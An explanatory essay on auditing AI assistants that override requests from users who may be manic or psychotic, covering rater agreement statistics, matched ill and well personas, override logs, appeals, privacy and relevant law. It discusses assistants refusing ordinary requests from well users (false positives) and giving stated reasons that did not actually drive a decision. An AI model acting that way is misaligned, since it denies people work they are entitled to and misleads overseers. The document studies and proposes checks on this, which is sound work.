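All these scores depend on someone knowing what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's announcement includes a model reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The assistant tells him that no outside force can do this, takes him through calming exercises, suggests people he could talk to, and asks which part frightens him most. Reese and colleagues drew up their seven questions with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists. The reply goes wrong at least three times by their standard, because it challenges the delusion, gives advice other than a referral, and encourages him to continue. Clinicians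 also helped with OpenAI's standard, but an assistant can't satisfy both.

The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians sounds respectable, but it includes the agreement people would reach by luck. Suppose two clinicians each rate the same 100 replies, and each approves of 80:

| | Second clinician approves | Second clinician disapproves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician approves | 67 | 13 | 80 |
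| First clinician disapproves | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 74 replies. But if each had approved of 80 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is therefore much lower:

(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

If each clinician had approved of half the replies, they would be expected to agree on 50% of them by chance, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but doesn't publish how many replies they approved of, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate kappa.

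In the example, when the first clinician disapproves of a reply, the second also disapproves in only 7 cases out of 20. An audit is meant to find bad replies, and the two clinicians mostly disagree about which replies those are.

Similarly, Flathers and colleagues' human coders agreed 77% of the time on whether a reply advised seeing a professional, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.39. The coders said yes to 74% of the replies, so chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement.

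Kappa can also make strong agreement look weak. If nearly every reply is fine, two careful raters may agree on 97% of them and still get a low kappa, because chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. Auditors should therefore publish the whole two-by-two table of the raters' judgments.

More training would remove some of the disagreement, but some of it is about values, and averaging would hide that. An auditor could instead show each case to ten clinicians and count a response as an error only if at least nine reject it. If six would have declined to write Owen's letter and four would have written it, either choice by the assistant would be defensible. The panel should also include people who have been manic, since they know what it is like to get such a reply.

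### The same request from a well person and an ill one

The best way to measure misses and false positives together is to use a matched pair, in which an ill persona and a well one make the same request. For example, Owen has worked on a formula for nine days and, at four in the morning, types a breathless request for a resignation letter. In the ill version, he says he no longer needs sleep and that his formula fails because the agencies falsified their records. In the well version, he is exhausted, works like this every spring before a conference, and wants to find his mistake.

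Suppose an auditor runs 100 such pairs on two assistants:

| | Declines for the ill Owen | Declines for the well Owen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Assistant B | 70 | 5 | 65 |

A test with only ill personas would rank A first. But A declines most people's requests at that hour, while B can partly distinguish users who are ill from those who aren't. Including healthy personas lets the developer see both kinds of mistake, though whether B is the better assistant still depends on how bad each kind is.

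The two versions must differ enough for someone to tell them apart, so clinicians who don't know which is which should read both first. If they can't identify the ill Owen, the auditor can't blame the assistant for failing to. To test equal treatment, the auditor should also vary things that ought not to matter, such as dialect or spelling, while keeping Owen's state the same.

No published audit appears to have used pairs like these. The closest is SIM-VAIL, which includes healthy users with the same six intentions, one of whom is considering an impulsive step such as quitting a job or sending an important message. But the model playing the user makes up the details, so the healthy user and the manic one don't make the same request. The judge also looks mainly for replies that are too agreeable. A chatbot that told the healthy user to see a psychiatrist would score worse on the stigma scale,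 which covers treating normal distress as illness, but could do well on most of the others. Aquilina and colleagues matched their conversations closely, but both users in each pair were in serious distress.

The number of well personas matters too. If an assistant makes no false positives in *n* independent conversations, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. SIM-VAIL had 18 healthy conversations for each chatbot, so even a perfect record would only rule out rates above about 15%. To show a rate below 0.1%, which is about what an assistant with so few ill users needs, an auditor would have to run 3,000 conversations with well users and find no false positives. Simulated users make that many conversations practical, but it would be harder to write 3,000 well personas as varied and odd as real people.

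### Checking decisions about real users

Tests before release can't cover everything real people will say, so a developer also needs to review what the assistant does after release, starting with a record of each time it overrides a user's request. A useful record would note what Owen asked for, what the assistant did instead, which of his messages it relied on, and what would have changed its decision. An entry such as "Declined the letter; user reports six hours' sleep in three nights and no tiredness; will draft at noon" would be enough.

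An assistant's stated reason for a response may not be what produced it. If an assistant says it declined a request because of the user's messages about sleep, an auditor can test this by deleting those messages and running the conversation again. If the assistant still declines, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

The assistant should also tell Owen at the time that it is declining and why, so that he can correct a mistake or appeal. The form of appeal should depend on how serious the assistant's action was. If it only refused to write a letter that he could write himself in two minutes, it is enough that the assistant considers his reply and can reverse its decision. If the developer locks his account, alerts someone or stores a note that he seems manic, he should be able to reach a person who can reverse that decision.

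Independent clinicians should review a random sample of overrides, whether or not anyone complained. Successful appeals would not reveal the false positive rate, because a manic person who is certain he is well may appeal within seconds, while a well person may just switch to another assistant. The clinicians should see only what the assistant could see, because knowing that a user was later hospitalized makes almost any warning seem justified. They should also give their own view before learning what the assistant did.

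The sample must include conversations in which the assistant did nothing, because those contain the missed cases. Choosing these conversations at random won't work. The detector imagined earlier misses 70 ill users in a million, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include fewer than one of them on average. Reviewers would need to oversample people who fell just short of a flag, then correct the totals for the oversampling.

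Clinicians can judge whether a response was reasonable, but not whether it helped. To learn that, the developer could ask users beforehand for permission to contact them a month later. A user who has recovered could say whether a refusal protected them, insulted them or made no difference. Those who were most unwell would be the least likely to reply, so the answers would probably make the assistant's responses seem more helpful than they were.

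Who pays the reviewers also matters. Microsoft AI funded the doctors' ratings in the SIM-VAIL study and employs one of the study's lead researchers, and Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine chatbots studied. The researchers disclose the funding and the job, and nothing suggests that either changed the results. But a developer's clinicians would be judging their employer's product, so they should at least be free to publish what they find.

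### How much would reviewers have to read?

Records of which users an assistant suspected of mania would be dangerous to keep, because they could leak or a court could order the company to hand them over in a custody dispute. Developers should store these records separately from users' profiles and delete them once the time for an appeal or review has passed.

Removing names from transcripts does not fully protect users' privacy. Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details in their transcripts, and eight people then checked the selected passages by hand for anything it had missed. They kept most passages to about 20 messages, partly because they could not reliably anonymise longer ones, but they found the worst behaviour in the long histories. An auditor who sees only short, anonymised extracts will miss how nine days of praise shaped the tenth, but reading all nine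 days will reveal where Owen works and what he thinks of his sister.

A workable compromise is to let a few outside clinicians read complete conversations on the company's premises, with the user's consent, and publish only totals. However, a user who is ill may be unable to consent, and one who suspects the company of spying will refuse. Asking for consent when people open an account, and again after they are well, would help somewhat.

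### Second opinions and tribunals

Psychiatry has had to build checks like these because its overrides are much more serious. In England and Wales, detaining someone for assessment normally requires an application from a specially approved professional and recommendations from two doctors, at least one with special experience of mental disorder. The detention can last up to 28 days, and the patient can apply to a tribunal made up of a judge, a doctor and a third member with relevant experience. The hospital must then show that the grounds for detention still hold. An independent doctor must approve certain treatments for detained patients who refuse them or can't consent. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a state needs at least "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone indefinitely.

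This kind of review isn't practical for every refusal an assistant makes. The detector imagined earlier would flag about 10,600 people in every million. At ten minutes each, reviewing one week's flags would take 1,770 hours, or a week's full-time work for 44 people. Convening three people over a three-line letter would also be excessive.

Some of the principles are easy to apply, though. The override should expire unless someone renews it. Whoever restricts the user should have to justify the restriction, so that the user doesn't have to prove he is sane. A second reviewer should examine the evidence directly, because one who reads only the first reviewer's summary will tend to agree with it. Another copy of the same model will also tend to agree, so it barely counts as a second opinion. Stronger responses should get more of the full procedure. A remark about sleep needs none of it, but a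 trained person should make the decision before anyone contacts Owen's family.

### What does the law require?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots. A general assistant that has become Owen's "partner" arguably fits, though a company could dispute that. Operators must have and publish a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.

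From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will give the public some information, but they aren't an audit in the sense described above, because the count doesn't show how many of the referred users were at risk or how many others the company missed. A company that showed a helpline number to everyone who mentioned a bad day would report a high count. The reporting duty also doesn't cover mania or psychosis, so if the assistant misjudged Owen in either direction, its maker wouldn't have to report it.

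State laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do not address how an assistant judges its users. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, but the framework covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the Illinois law resembles California's, its auditors will probably check precautions against catastrophes rather than how an assistant treats a sleepless user.

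European data protection law comes closer to an individual right of appeal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally demand human review of a decision that a computer made alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account or alerting a relative might qualify, but declining to draft a letter is unlikely to. A stored record of the suspicion that Owen is manic would probably count as health data, which companies may process only on limited grounds. Owen could ask for a copy, but he would first have to suspect that the record existed.
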